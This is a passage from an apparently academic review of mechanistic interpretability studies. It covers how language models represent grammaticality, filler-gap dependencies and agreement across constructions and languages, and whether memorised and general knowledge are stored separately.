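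Li and Kim's null probes don't rule out reliance on surface cues. Shuffling all the labels breaks their link to surface cues as well as to grammaticality, so a probe that relied on a cue would also beat the null probes. For agreement, a stricter test would compare sentences with the same verb and the same nearest noun, such as "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet is", where only the subject determines which is correct.

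### Invented words

A probe can also use word meanings to guess a sentence's structure. In a sentence about a dog, a ball and chasing, it can guess the subject without any grammar, because dogs chase balls. To remove these clues, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested probes on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", which are grammatical but meaningless. They used BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and trained two kinds of probe on ordinary text to recover which words in a sentence depend on each other. Every combination of probe and model did worse on the nonsense sentences than on ordinary text, and one kind of probe found 15.4 percentage points fewer of the correct links on average.

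They attribute the result to semantic cues in the training data. This is probably part of the explanation, but the models may also analyse unfamiliar words less well, in which case some of the information was missing from the hidden states. Measuring the models' own agreement accuracy on the same sentences would help separate the two explanations.

Later studies control for word meaning in other ways. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) subtract each word's initial vector from its later hidden states before training a probe. Li and Kim's senseless sentences contained only real words, so it isn't yet known whether their grammaticality direction would also work on sentences with invented words, which they plan to use next.

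### What transfer supports

Together, the two studies are strong evidence that language models, at least those with a billion parameters or more, represent grammaticality to some degree. A direction that works across different errors, several languages and reversed probabilities can't be a list of memorised sentences. The studies don't settle Katzir's larger argument, which is about models as theories of the human mind. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) rejects models as such theories on the grounds that human language works in a fundamentally different way. The probe results are compatible with that view, because two very different systems could both separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

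The result is also limited evidence about abstract structure, because a direction that responds to both a wrong verb and shuffled words represents something like "this sentence has gone wrong" rather than "plural subject". Li and Kim note that nobody has yet linked the direction to the model's representation of sentence structure. Nor can it explain most flips, because a good paraphrase is as grammatical as the original. But it could help detect clumsy paraphrases, such as some of the automatic synonym replacements that lowered accuracy in Ruzzetti and colleagues' experiments.

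### Readable but not necessarily used

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models whose hidden states reveal more syntax also behave more grammatically. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters and compared the probes' accuracy with the models' BLiMP scores. None predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. The accuracy of the most common kind of probe explained about 5% of the variation in overall scores between models, which is within the range of chance, and less than 1% of the variation in subject-verb agreement scores.

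The only significant relationship was for pronouns such as "themselves", and Agarwal and colleagues distrust it because a control probe trained on word meanings instead of syntax also correlated strongly with one of the grammar tests. They also checked, within single models, whether the probe found the link between subject and verb in the sentences where the model preferred the right verb. The two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time.

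This means that a high probe score is poor evidence about behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the models don't use the structure that the probes find. With 32 models whose scores are fairly similar, a modest relationship could go unnoticed, and a probe may miss a link that the model represents in another form. Li and Kim found a similar mismatch: their probes detected some kinds of error better than sentence probability did in nearly all models, and others worse.

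Grammaticality probes also read hidden states too late to explain why a model produced a wrong verb. A language model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at the full stop can't have influenced a verb earlier in the sentence. Even the critical region is too late, because it contains the verb itself. When the model chooses between "like" and "likes" after "These dogs", the two versions of the sentence are still identical, so no probe could tell them apart. The grammaticality direction may affect what the model writes after an error, but the cause of a wrong verb must already be present in the hidden states before it.

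## Causal tests of shared grammatical structure

Yao and colleagues used a *transfer test* when they swapped number signals. In a transfer test, researchers insert an internal signal from one sentence into another and check whether the model's predictions change accordingly. Their sentences were all quite similar. If such a swap also works between very different constructions, the model probably uses at least part of the same mechanism for both. Most of the evidence on this comes from another part of grammar.

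### Fillers and gaps

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" but comes at the start of its clause. Linguists call "who" the *filler* and the empty place after "liked" the *gap*, and the link between them is a *filler–gap dependency*. The filler affects what can follow the verb. "I know who the man liked" can end there, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". The last three words are the same in both, so to predict what comes next, the model has to carry information from the filler to the verb.

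*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) studies seven constructions with a filler-gap dependency. The arrows point to the expected continuation.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked → . | I know that the man liked → him |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked → . | I wonder if the man liked → him |
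| Direct question | Who did the man like → ? | Did the man like → him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked → was | The boy and the man liked → him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked → . | It was clear that the man liked → the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked → was | That the man liked → it |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked → . | Actually, the man liked → the boy |

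Many linguists think these constructions share an underlying structure. But a model could learn each separately, or rely on a cue such as "no object is needed after *who*". That cue wouldn't work for the cleft or the topicalization, where the filler is "the boy".

### Distributed alignment search

Instead of a whole activation, *distributed alignment search* (DAS) replaces only the part of a hidden state that lies along one learned direction:

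new state = b + (s·a − b·a)a

Here b is the hidden state from the *base* sentence, which the model is processing, and s is the hidden state from the matching position in the *source* sentence. The direction a is a vector of length 1, and the dot products s·a and b·a measure how far each state lies along it.

For example, let b = (2, 1), s = (−1, 3) and a = (1, 0). Then s·a = −1 and b·a = 2, so the new state is

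(2, 1) + (−1 − 2)(1, 0) = (−1, 1)

The new state takes its first number from the source and keeps its second from the base. With a = (0.6, 0.8) instead, s·a is 1.8 and b·a is 2, so the new state is (1.88, 0.84), almost the same as b. How much the swap changes the state therefore depends on the direction.

Boguraev and colleagues trained the direction a using 200 sentences and their counterparts for each construction. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted a until the swap made the model predict the source sentence's continuation. They did this separately for each layer and for each position from the filler onwards. They could then apply a trained direction to constructions it had not been trained on.

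To measure the effect, they used a log-odds score, which Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, write as

score = log [P(base answer) / P(source answer)] before + log [P(source answer) / P(base answer)] after

Suppose the base sentence is "I know that the man liked". Before the swap, "him" has a probability of 0.6 and the full stop 0.1, a ratio of 6. After the swap, the full stop has a probability of 0.5 and "him" 0.05, a ratio of 10. The score is log 6 + log 10 = log 60, or about 4.1 with natural logarithms. A score of zero means the swap had no effect. A high score doesn't always mean that the prediction changed. If "him" starts out 90 times as probable as the full stop and ends up twice as probable, the score is log 45, or about 3.8, but "him" is still more probable.

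### Transfer between seven constructions

In their main experiment, Boguraev and colleagues trained directions in Pythia-1.4b on six constructions and tested them on the seventh. In single-clause sentences, transfer was significantly stronger than for either of two controls at every position they tested. Results were similar in two larger Pythia models.

The first control was subject–verb agreement, which also links two separated words but involves no gap. The second contrasted verbs that need no object, such as "ran", with verbs that do, such as "liked". It had the same continuations as many of the filler–gap sentences and was meant to rule out a direction that simply makes a full stop more likely. However, only the verb matters in these control sentences, and the earlier words differ in irrelevant ways, such as "Last night" instead of "Yesterday". A swap at those earlier words carries over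 no relevant difference, so a low score there was almost guaranteed, and the control is more informative at the verb.

Transfer also depended on whether the filler was *animate* (a person or animal). A direction trained with "who" worked less well on sentences with "what", even within the same construction. Standard accounts of filler–gap structure give animacy no such role. The results suggest that the model shares structure across constructions but represents it together with some information about the words, which is between memorising each construction separately and using one fully abstract signal.

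Directions trained on frequent constructions tended to transfer somewhat better to other constructions, and rare constructions tended to receive more transfer. The researchers suggest that models learn robust mechanisms for frequent constructions and reuse them for rare ones. But this pattern is based on only seven data points, and two of them are clear exceptions. Relative clauses were the most frequent construction but transferred poorly to others, and topicalization was rare but received little transfer. The researchers attribute both exceptions to a lack of similarity to the other constructions, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

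Transfer was weakest between simple sentences and sentences with an extra clause, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Directions from the simple sentences worked through "nurse", up to which point the two kinds of sentence have the same form. The effect fell sharply at "said", then slowly recovered, and was clearly above the controls at "liked". So the model processes the two kinds of sentence partly in the same way, but much of the signal seems to take another form while the gap is still several words away.

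Desai and Nair repeated part of this work on a much smaller model, trained on about 100 million words that roughly match what an English-speaking child hears by the age of 12. They compared direct questions, which are common, with topicalization, which is almost absent from speech to children. These are the highest average scores at any layer:

| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
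|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

The direction from questions kept 59% of its effect on topicalization, while the direction from topicalization kept 80% on questions. This is the opposite of what one would expect from frequency, although the difference disappeared with further training. Matching animacy again helped, by 0.67 on average. The scores were around 3 after 10 million words and passed 8 after about 50 million. Since children are sensitive to these dependencies by 18 months, Desai and Nair conclude that the model needs far more data than children do.

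### Shared heads for gaps, but not for "any"

DAS on hidden states doesn't show which components produced the signal. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) therefore patched individual attention heads and MLP blocks, mainly in Pythia 1B. They used the same seven constructions with a much larger vocabulary and several possible continuations. The same few middle-layer heads, including two in layer 7 and one in layer 9 (counting from 0), were the most important in all seven constructions. These heads carry information about the filler to the verb. A control task about capital cities showed a different pattern.

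Kumon and Yanaka then strengthened these three heads' outputs by up to 50% and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy on the filler–gap sets rose or stayed the same with one partial exception, even for kinds of gap that they hadn't used to find the heads. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement also improved, but only when another noun came between the subject and verb. This suggests that the heads help link distant words in general. Strengthening them also improved performance on HANS, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another without relying on superficial similarities between the two. So the heads seem to help with structure in some cases where a surface cue is misleading.

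Kumon and Yanaka found no comparable mechanism for *negative polarity items*, words such as "any" that need a suitable context. "No student has liked any" can begin a sentence, but "The student has liked any" can't. Words such as "if" and "only" can also make "any" acceptable, as can questions and superlatives. Because "some" is often possible in both kinds of sentence, they measured how patching changed the probability of "any" itself. The important components differed between the eight contexts they tested. They suggest this is because "any" depends on meaning as well as syntax. If they are right, rewording "no" as "if" may lead the model to use different components even though "any" is correct in both sentences. Patching therefore doesn't always find a shared mechanism for constructions that linguists group together.

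Frequency affected how quickly the filler–gap mechanism developed. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts. Patching scores for embedded questions with "know" were close to their final level after 4,000 training steps, while scores for pseudo-clefts were still below their final level after 10,000. By the end of training, at step 143,000, the same heads handled both constructions.

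### Can a learned direction mislead?

Kumon and Yanaka also compared DAS with plain patching on sentences made from entirely new words. The pattern of patching scores stayed the same, but the DAS directions generalised poorly, which suggests they had partly fitted the training vocabulary. The new sentences also followed a different template, so the vocabulary may not be the only reason. DAS came closer to patching when applied to single heads.

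Patching has no trained part that could overfit, and it copies a new activation for each pair of sentences. But a DAS direction that works in two constructions is better evidence of a common signal than a shared head, provided the direction also works on new words.

A second problem is that a swap can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this a *dormant pathway*. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between the two prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output but is the same for both prompts. Let the output equal the second number, and let

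b = (0, 0), s = (2, 0), a = (1, 1)/√2

Both prompts give an output of 0. Replacing the whole activation with s also gives 0, so this component can't be what makes the model treat the prompts differently. But the DAS formula gives

(0, 0) + (√2 − 0)(1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1)

and the output becomes 1. The direction takes the difference between the prompts from the first number and passes it on through the second. A researcher who looked only at the output might conclude that the component normally carries the property.

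Makelov and colleagues expect this problem mostly inside MLP blocks, whose internal activations have many directions that the block's output ignores. They consider swaps in the main hidden states less prone to it. Boguraev and colleagues made their swaps in those states, which is a reason to give their results more weight.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that such cases reflect how networks spread information over many units and are not illusions. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part of it that has no effect on later layers and checking whether the direction's effect remains. Wu and colleagues apply this test to a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is their sum, weighted by 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries x to the output,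 so (0, 0, 1) is clearly the right direction. When the network is given 1, replacing the value along this direction with its value for an input of 5 changes the output to 5, as it should. After the part with no effect is removed from the direction, the same swap gives only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject the direction.

Wu and colleagues also point out that in one of the original experiments, GPT-2 gets the task right 91.6% of the time, but the supposedly misleading MLP directions produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time. They see this as a failure to find any relevant structure.

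The reply shows that the test can reject good directions, but it doesn't remove the original concern. Explaining a flip requires knowing what the model did with that prompt, and a route that neither prompt normally uses can't explain the flip. Patching the whole component is a useful first check. It has no effect in the example with two numbers, which would be a reason to distrust the learned direction.

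The third problem arises if researchers drop the restriction to a single direction. A hidden state usually contains enough information to tell one prompt from another, so a sufficiently flexible mapping could compute any variable the researchers chose from the prompt's identity and make almost any algorithm appear to fit the model. *Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, 2026) cites Sutter and colleagues (2025) for this danger. A single direction is much less flexible, but it may miss properties that the model represents in a more complicated way, and it can still give misleading results. Rozner and Shain note that earlier work found substantial DAS effects in models with random weights, which can't have learned any grammar.

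### Changing one example and tracking the effect

Rozner and Shain propose a method that needs no learned direction. They fine-tune the model on a single altered example, usually for one to five steps, and measure how the change affects its predictions on other examples. If two examples depend on the same representation, a change to one should spread to the other. The training loss is

loss = log P(original word | context) − log P(new word | context)

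so training makes the original word less likely and the new one more likely. A log-odds score then measures the same shift in other sentences.

In one experiment, researchers trained RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, to drop the "-er" from a word, writing, for example, "tall" where the sentence requires "taller". The suffix has a second function, which is to turn verbs like "teach" into nouns like "teacher". In a model with random weights, the change spread to words that shared a token with the altered word, whatever the function of their suffix. In the pretrained model, it spread to words whose suffix had the same function (an average score of 1.73) and hardly at all to words whose suffix had the other (0.003). Pretraining had made grammatical function, rather than shared tokens, the main influence on where the change spread.

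For filler–gap sentences, Rozner and Shain used Pythia 1.4B and the earlier study's data. They trained the model to continue "I know who the man liked" with "him" instead of a full stop, then looked for a similar change in the other constructions. They also used better controls, subtracting the effect on matching sentences without a gap, such as those with "that" instead of "who", and ensuring that no test used the continuations from training. The original study hadn't kept training and test continuations separate, so some of the transfer it found may have come from similar continuations across constructions.

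After 512 training steps, the change spread about equally to sentences with and without a gap. The effects on the two types began to differ by step 2,000, and in the finished model the effect was much stronger for sentences with a gap. In a model with random weights, the change didn't spread at all. It also spread between simple sentences and those with an extra clause, so the weak DAS transfer between them doesn't mean the model has separate mechanisms. Fine-tuning barely affected the model otherwise, raising its perplexity on ordinary text from 23.58 to 23.60.

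This supports the claim of shared structure without relying on a learned direction. But the method doesn't show where in the model the shared representation is or how to control it, and it worked less well on words that span several tokens. Researchers could apply it to paraphrases by altering a model's answer to one wording of a question and checking whether its answer to another wording changes too, with a different question in similar words as a control.

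### Gaps that depend on the words

A sentence can have the right form for a gap and still sound wrong. "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine, while "I know what she hates art and loves" is not. Linguists call structures that block a gap *islands*. Both examples have the same structure, so only the choice of words determines whether it is an island.

Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, tested 25 models on 33 such phrases that people had rated for acceptability. They measured how strongly each model linked the filler to the gap:

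link = [S(it | what) − S(it | that)] − [S(. | what) − S(. | that)]

S is surprisal, so the result is high when "what" makes an object such as "it" less expected and a full stop more expected. The correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

The researchers then trained DAS directions on ordinary questions such as "I saw what she got" and applied them to the 33 phrases in three small models. To guard against overfitting, they subtracted the effect of directions trained on swapped labels. The directions had a larger effect on phrases where the model itself linked filler and gap more strongly. This suggests that the models use the ordinary filler–gap mechanism for these sentences and block it to different degrees, instead of having a separate rule for each phrase.

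To find what causes the blocking, the researchers trained further directions to turn unacceptable phrases into acceptable ones. All 33 phrases fell along these directions roughly in order of how well the models accepted a gap. In GPT-2, ordinary text near the acceptable end contained phrases like "crept up and stolen", where "and" joins steps of one event, and text near the other end contained phrases like "books and papers". The researchers suggest that the model represents two senses of "and". However, a simple classifier using the average word vectors of each phrase's first verb phrase could perfectly separate the acceptable and unacceptable phrases among the 16 available for training. The researchers acknowledge that the directions may therefore reflect some simpler property of those words, such as whether the first verb has an object.

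### Transfer between languages

Switching languages is a more demanding kind of rewording because most of the words change. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) trained DAS directions in one language and used them in others. They studied subject–verb agreement, pronoun gender and filler–gap questions in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. The study covered 15 languages, though not every language had all three phenomena.

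Directions transferred between languages significantly better than to the two main controls. One control used the same sentences with unrelated continuations, such as "dog" after a singular subject and "run" after a plural one. The other applied each direction to a different grammatical phenomenon. For agreement and filler–gap sentences, the directions also generally worked with grammatical continuations not used in training, so they didn't depend only on particular output words.

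Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Such languages also tend to share tokens and related words, and the study can't separate these influences. Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, since directions also transferred between languages with different scripts. The amount of training data mattered less than expected. The languages with the most transfer to and from others tended to be those most similar to the other languages, but these correlations are based on only 7 to 13 languages.

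### Do different kinds of agreement share units?

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, 2025) compared subject–verb agreement with other kinds, such as those in "these dogs" and "the girls hurt themselves". They studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentences, they found the 1% of each model's units (single numbers in the hidden states) whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

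Searches on two halves of a set had 63% to 95% of their units in common, compared with 1% by chance. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentences from the same set by 7.6 percentage points on average, while removing random units lowered it by 1.7. The 7.6-point average covers large differences between models, from 20.9 points for Gemma to 0.8 for DeepSeek.

Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units with each other, but only 6% to 8% with other grammatical phenomena. However, the units found by replacing nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar, overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. That is only slightly less than the overlap between some kinds of agreement. Part of the shared set may therefore respond to changed or unexpected words in general.

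Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analysis as primarily correlational. They showed that the units identified for a set of sentences matter for that set, but they did not show that the shared units matter for several kinds of agreement. They also identified the units at the last token, after the model had read any error. The low overlap in units between other phenomena doesn't contradict the filler–gap results. A direction can combine many units, so two constructions could share a direction without having the same most active units.

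Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, looked for information about the subject's grammatical number before the verb. Using sentence openings like "The keys to the cabinet", with one noun between subject and verb, they trained a mask to keep only the neurons in a block that make its output fall into one group for singular subjects and another for plural ones. In GPT-2 Small, removing the neurons found in the attention block of layer 6 made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are". The same happened in sentences with two nouns between subject and verb, which the mask hadn't been trained on. Removing the same number of random neurons had no such effect.

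This is some evidence for a mechanism for grammatical number that works across sentence structures, but only in one small model. Lepori and colleagues failed to find a similar circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Medium. Removing neurons can show that the model depends on them, but it doesn't show that inserting their signal elsewhere would change the verb.

None of these studies examined flips, but researchers could apply DAS to them directly. If a model predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" but "is" after "The cabinet keys", they could train a number direction on other sentences that the model gets right, then use it to copy the plural signal from the first phrase into the second. If the model then predicted "are", it could still use the signal in the second wording but probably hadn't produced it strongly enough. If it still predicted "is", even though the same direction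 worked in other sentences with new words, the model might represent number differently in that wording, or a later part of the model might be overriding the signal.

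## Whether memorised and general knowledge are stored separately

The transfer tests suggest that language models reuse some grammatical signals across constructions. But models also store a lot of information about particular words, facts and passages. If they stored this information separately from their general rules, researchers could remove it and test whether a model still answered reworded prompts correctly.

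"Memorisation" can mean at least four things, and rewording affects them differently:

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Likely effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | Continuing a famous quotation word for word | The model may not recognise the passage |
| Stored fact | Paris is the capital of France | None, if the model understands the question |
| Knowledge about one word | Which nouns tend to follow "give" | It stops helping if a synonym replaces the word |
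| Surface shortcut | Matching the verb to the nearest noun | The answer changes if the nearest noun changes |

Evidence about one kind of knowledge need not apply to another. A nearest-noun shortcut, for instance, is an incorrect general rule that a model may apply to millions of sentences, so it isn't memorised in the way a quotation is. Ruzzetti and colleagues also found that models could depend on familiar wording without being able to reproduce it.

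### Removing low-curvature directions from the weights

Some of the best evidence for separate storage comes from the model's weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted directions in the weights by how sharply the training loss curves along them. A small change to the weights raises the loss quickly in a high-curvature direction but makes little difference in a low-curvature one.

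The curvature is high for a single memorised passage, because a small change to the weights can make the model lose the passage. But each passage is sensitive to different directions. Suppose each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and 1 in a direction they all share. Averaged over the passages, each passage's own direction has a curvature of 100/1,000 = 0.1, while the shared direction still has 1. Memorised text should therefore be in directions with lower average curvature than those of general mechanisms.

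The researchers applied this to the MLP blocks of OLMo-2 7B, using an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, they did the following:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model, recording the activations a that enter W and the gradients g at its output.
2. Compute the matrices A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ, and find their eigenvectors (v for A, u for G) and eigenvalues (μ for A, λ for G).
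3. Rewrite W as a sum of simple parts, one for each pair of eigenvectors: W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
4. Estimate the curvature of each part as λᵢμⱼ.
5. Keep the parts with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

For example, if the values of λ are 3 and 1 and those of μ are 4 and 1, the four parts have curvatures of 12, 3, 4 and 1. The total is 20, so the first part alone makes up 60% of it, and the edit removes the other three.

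Directions differed only moderately in how strongly they responded to memorised and ordinary text. At the input to layer 22, the half with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text, and the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. Still, editing two matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 almost eliminated recitation of memorised training passages. Given 64 tokens of a passage, the original model reproduced the next 48 exactly in 99.9% of cases and the edited model in 3.4%. For historical quotations, which were not used to choose the edit, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method that learns from examples of what to forget reduced it only to 60.0%.

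Other abilities suffered much less:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

The errors were often specific. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It lost up to 78% of its original accuracy on the rarest factual relations, such as a company and its CEO, while its accuracy on common ones, such as a country and its largest city, changed by a few points. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84.

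Part of the gap between recitation and factual recall is probably due to answer length. If the edited model had a 93% chance of getting each token right, it would complete only 0.93⁴⁸, or about 3%, of the 48-token passages. The quotations required eight tokens, so a success rate of 16.1% corresponds to about 80% per token, which is within the range for factual questions. These calculations suggest that recitation may not be much more fragile per token than factual recall, although they treat all tokens as equally hard and independent, and factual answers can also take several tokens.

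Curvature may not be essential either. A simpler edit, which removed the directions that contribute least to the weight matrices, reduced recitation to 3.0% and quotations to 17.5%, with slightly lower perplexity. In the 1-billion-parameter model, though, the curvature method did better on quotations (27.7% against 39.6%). Merullo and colleagues also caution that low-curvature directions may contain precise mechanisms for arithmetic as well as memorised answers.

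The results provide little evidence about surface shortcuts, because a shortcut that the model uses on much of its training text would have high average curvature, so the edit should keep it. Comparing flip rates before and after the edit would help test whether flips come mainly from reliance on memorised passages. If they do, the edited model should fail on the original prompts as well as the reworded ones.

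### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy meanings

A model can also copy either the wording of a text or its meaning. *Induction heads* are attention heads that copy text from earlier in the prompt. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that models also have *concept induction heads*, which copy whole words or names at once.

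To find them, the researchers wrote prompts in which a series of random tokens precedes a word such as "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The random tokens then appear again, so the model should expect the word to follow. In a second prompt, different tokens replace the first half, leaving nothing to copy. The researchers patched one head's output from the first prompt into the second, at the last token before the word should reappear. They then calculated two scores:

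- **Token copying:** the average rise in the probability of the very next token, using random tokens in place of the word.
- **Concept copying:** the average rise in the probability of the word's second token, here "ax", one step later.

A head that copied only the next token would promote "w" but would not be expected to promote "ax". Mostly different heads scored highest on the two measures. Token heads attended to the next token to be copied, while concept heads attended to the end of the word, where models tend to gather its meaning.

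The researchers then replaced the outputs of the top heads with their averages and tested the model on lists of ten words followed by copies, translations, synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7b, the results were as follows:

| Heads removed | Copying nonsense tokens | Translations, synonyms and antonyms | Copying English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token heads | Fails | Little change | Little change |
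| Concept heads | Little change | Accuracy drops | Little change |

This is good evidence for two routes, because removing either set of heads damaged one ability but not the other. The model could still copy English words after either removal, presumably because both routes can copy them. With 32 token heads removed, the model began to paraphrase. When asked to repeat a sentence containing "my comments to his lines", it wrote "my comments on his lines" and left out another phrase.

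Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but removing token heads gave a less clear result in Pythia-6.9b. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, and some heads acted as both token heads and concept heads. In OLMo-2-7b, several concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, so concept heads may develop from token heads.

Because these heads copy from the prompt rather than the training data, the experiment shows separate routes for handling wording and meaning, but not separate stores of memorised and general knowledge. It could still help explain flips. If a model's correct answer depended on copying an exact string, removing the token heads should make the model fail on the original prompt in the same way it fails on the reworded one.

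### Starting and continuing a recitation

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for circuits that reproduce training text. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages from the training data of GPT-Neo-125M, a small model. Given 50 tokens of each passage, the model could reproduce the next 50 exactly. They shortened each prompt until the model began to write something else. This let them study two tasks, starting a recitation and continuing one.

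The smallest circuits that Lasy and colleagues accepted had 141 edges for starting to recite a memorised text (0.43% of the model's edges) and 14 for continuing (0.04%). Corrupting the 141-edge circuit also stopped recitations already under way, lowering the model's accuracy on the next memorised token from 97% to about 13%. The 14-edge circuit transferred poorly to starting recitations, with a faithfulness of 0.41. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small "trigger" circuit starts the recitation, while the text itself is spread more widely through the model.

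The circuits are less reliable than their small size suggests. The circuit for starting a recitation had between 141 and 3,769 edges, depending on how the researchers scored edges and measured success. The two small circuits also did badly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from specially matched prompts. Corrupting the circuits stopped recitation of other kinds of text, such as computer code, but using them to induce recitation of such text had little effect. To show that the trigger is separate from general mechanisms, researchers would also need to show that disrupting it leaves ordinary predictions intact.

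Some of the passages may not require much memory. One prompt describes a person as a South Korean fencer, and the model has to choose between a full stop and "who". It could learn the usual choice from many similar biographies. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier argue in *Guess or Recall?* that researchers should study such cases separately. They sorted passages memorised by three Pythia models into "guess", where repetition or a template in the prompt largely determines the continuation, and "recall", which covers the rest.

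They then trained separate neural networks as classifiers to assign passages to these groups, or to a third group of non-memorised text, using only the language model's attention weights. The lowest F1 score for any group was 89.0%, compared with 64.7% for an older division into four groups. (F1 combines the share of a group's passages that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that group that are correct.) Guessing mainly involved the lower layers, and recall mainly involved short-range attention in the final layers. These locations come from analysing the classifiers, not from intervening on the language models, but they are a reason not to expect a single circuit for all memorised text.

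### Correct sums beneath memorised wrong answers

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) test whether a model that memorises an answer contradicting a rule stops using the rule for that question. They trained a small four-layer model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had answers with every digit wrong. They also trained an eight-layer model on questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers. Both models had to learn a general method to answer new questions, but could fit the wrong answers only by memorising them.

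By step 4,000 of training, the addition model gave the correct sum for almost all of the mislabelled problems, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000 it began to give the memorised wrong ones instead. Yet it continued to compute the correct sums. Applied to the first digit of the answer, the logit lens showed:

| Layer | Correct digit | Memorised wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 50% | about 10% |
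| 3 (the last) | about 0% | about 100% |

The pattern was similar when the researchers trained a larger model, with the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, from scratch on the same task.

The memorised answers also seem to depend on the general computation. To work out the answer to the question about Adam, the model first has to identify the mentor, Drew. Recalling a memorised answer to the whole question doesn't require this step. But when Du and colleagues removed information about the mentor from the hidden states, the model became substantially worse at producing memorised wrong answers. The effect was smaller than on new questions, so the model must also have used other information to retrieve the memorised answers.

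The circuits are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The circuit for new problems was often entirely contained in the circuit for memorised answers. But for addition, the memorisation circuit had very many edges, and a circuit that includes much of the model will contain most of any smaller circuit.

Individual neurons show more clearly how memorisation worked. For 3536 + 4028, the model had memorised the wrong answer, 6108, instead of the correct one, 7564. The most influential neuron was normally active for sums of 2,000 to 4,000 and of 7,000 to 9,000. Memorisation lowered its activation on this problem from 2.07 to 0.18 but left its pattern on other problems largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced late MLP activations with those from before memorisation, the model stopped giving many of the memorised wrong answers but could still solve new problems.

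So memorised answers seem to depend on the general computation much more than it depends on them. The study is therefore compatible with the results on curvature, because an edit can remove what a model has memorised without damaging the general computation.

The setup favoured this outcome because most labels were correct and the models learned the rule first. In other experiments, models memorise their training data and learn a rule only much later, which is called *grokking*. Quotations also differ from wrong sums because no rule would give a different answer for a quotation. Small models can also develop separate mechanisms when the task requires it, as in the earlier control experiment that contrasted copying with a memorised mapping.

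Du and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on its general computation when a changed prompt no longer retrieves the memorised answer. Rewording would then turn a correct answer into a wrong one if the model had memorised the correct answer but its general computation was wrong. They also distinguish memorised wrong labels, which barely affected performance on new problems, from misleading correlations in training data, which can harm it badly. Surface shortcuts are a case of such misleading correlations.

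### Memorisation and grammar during training

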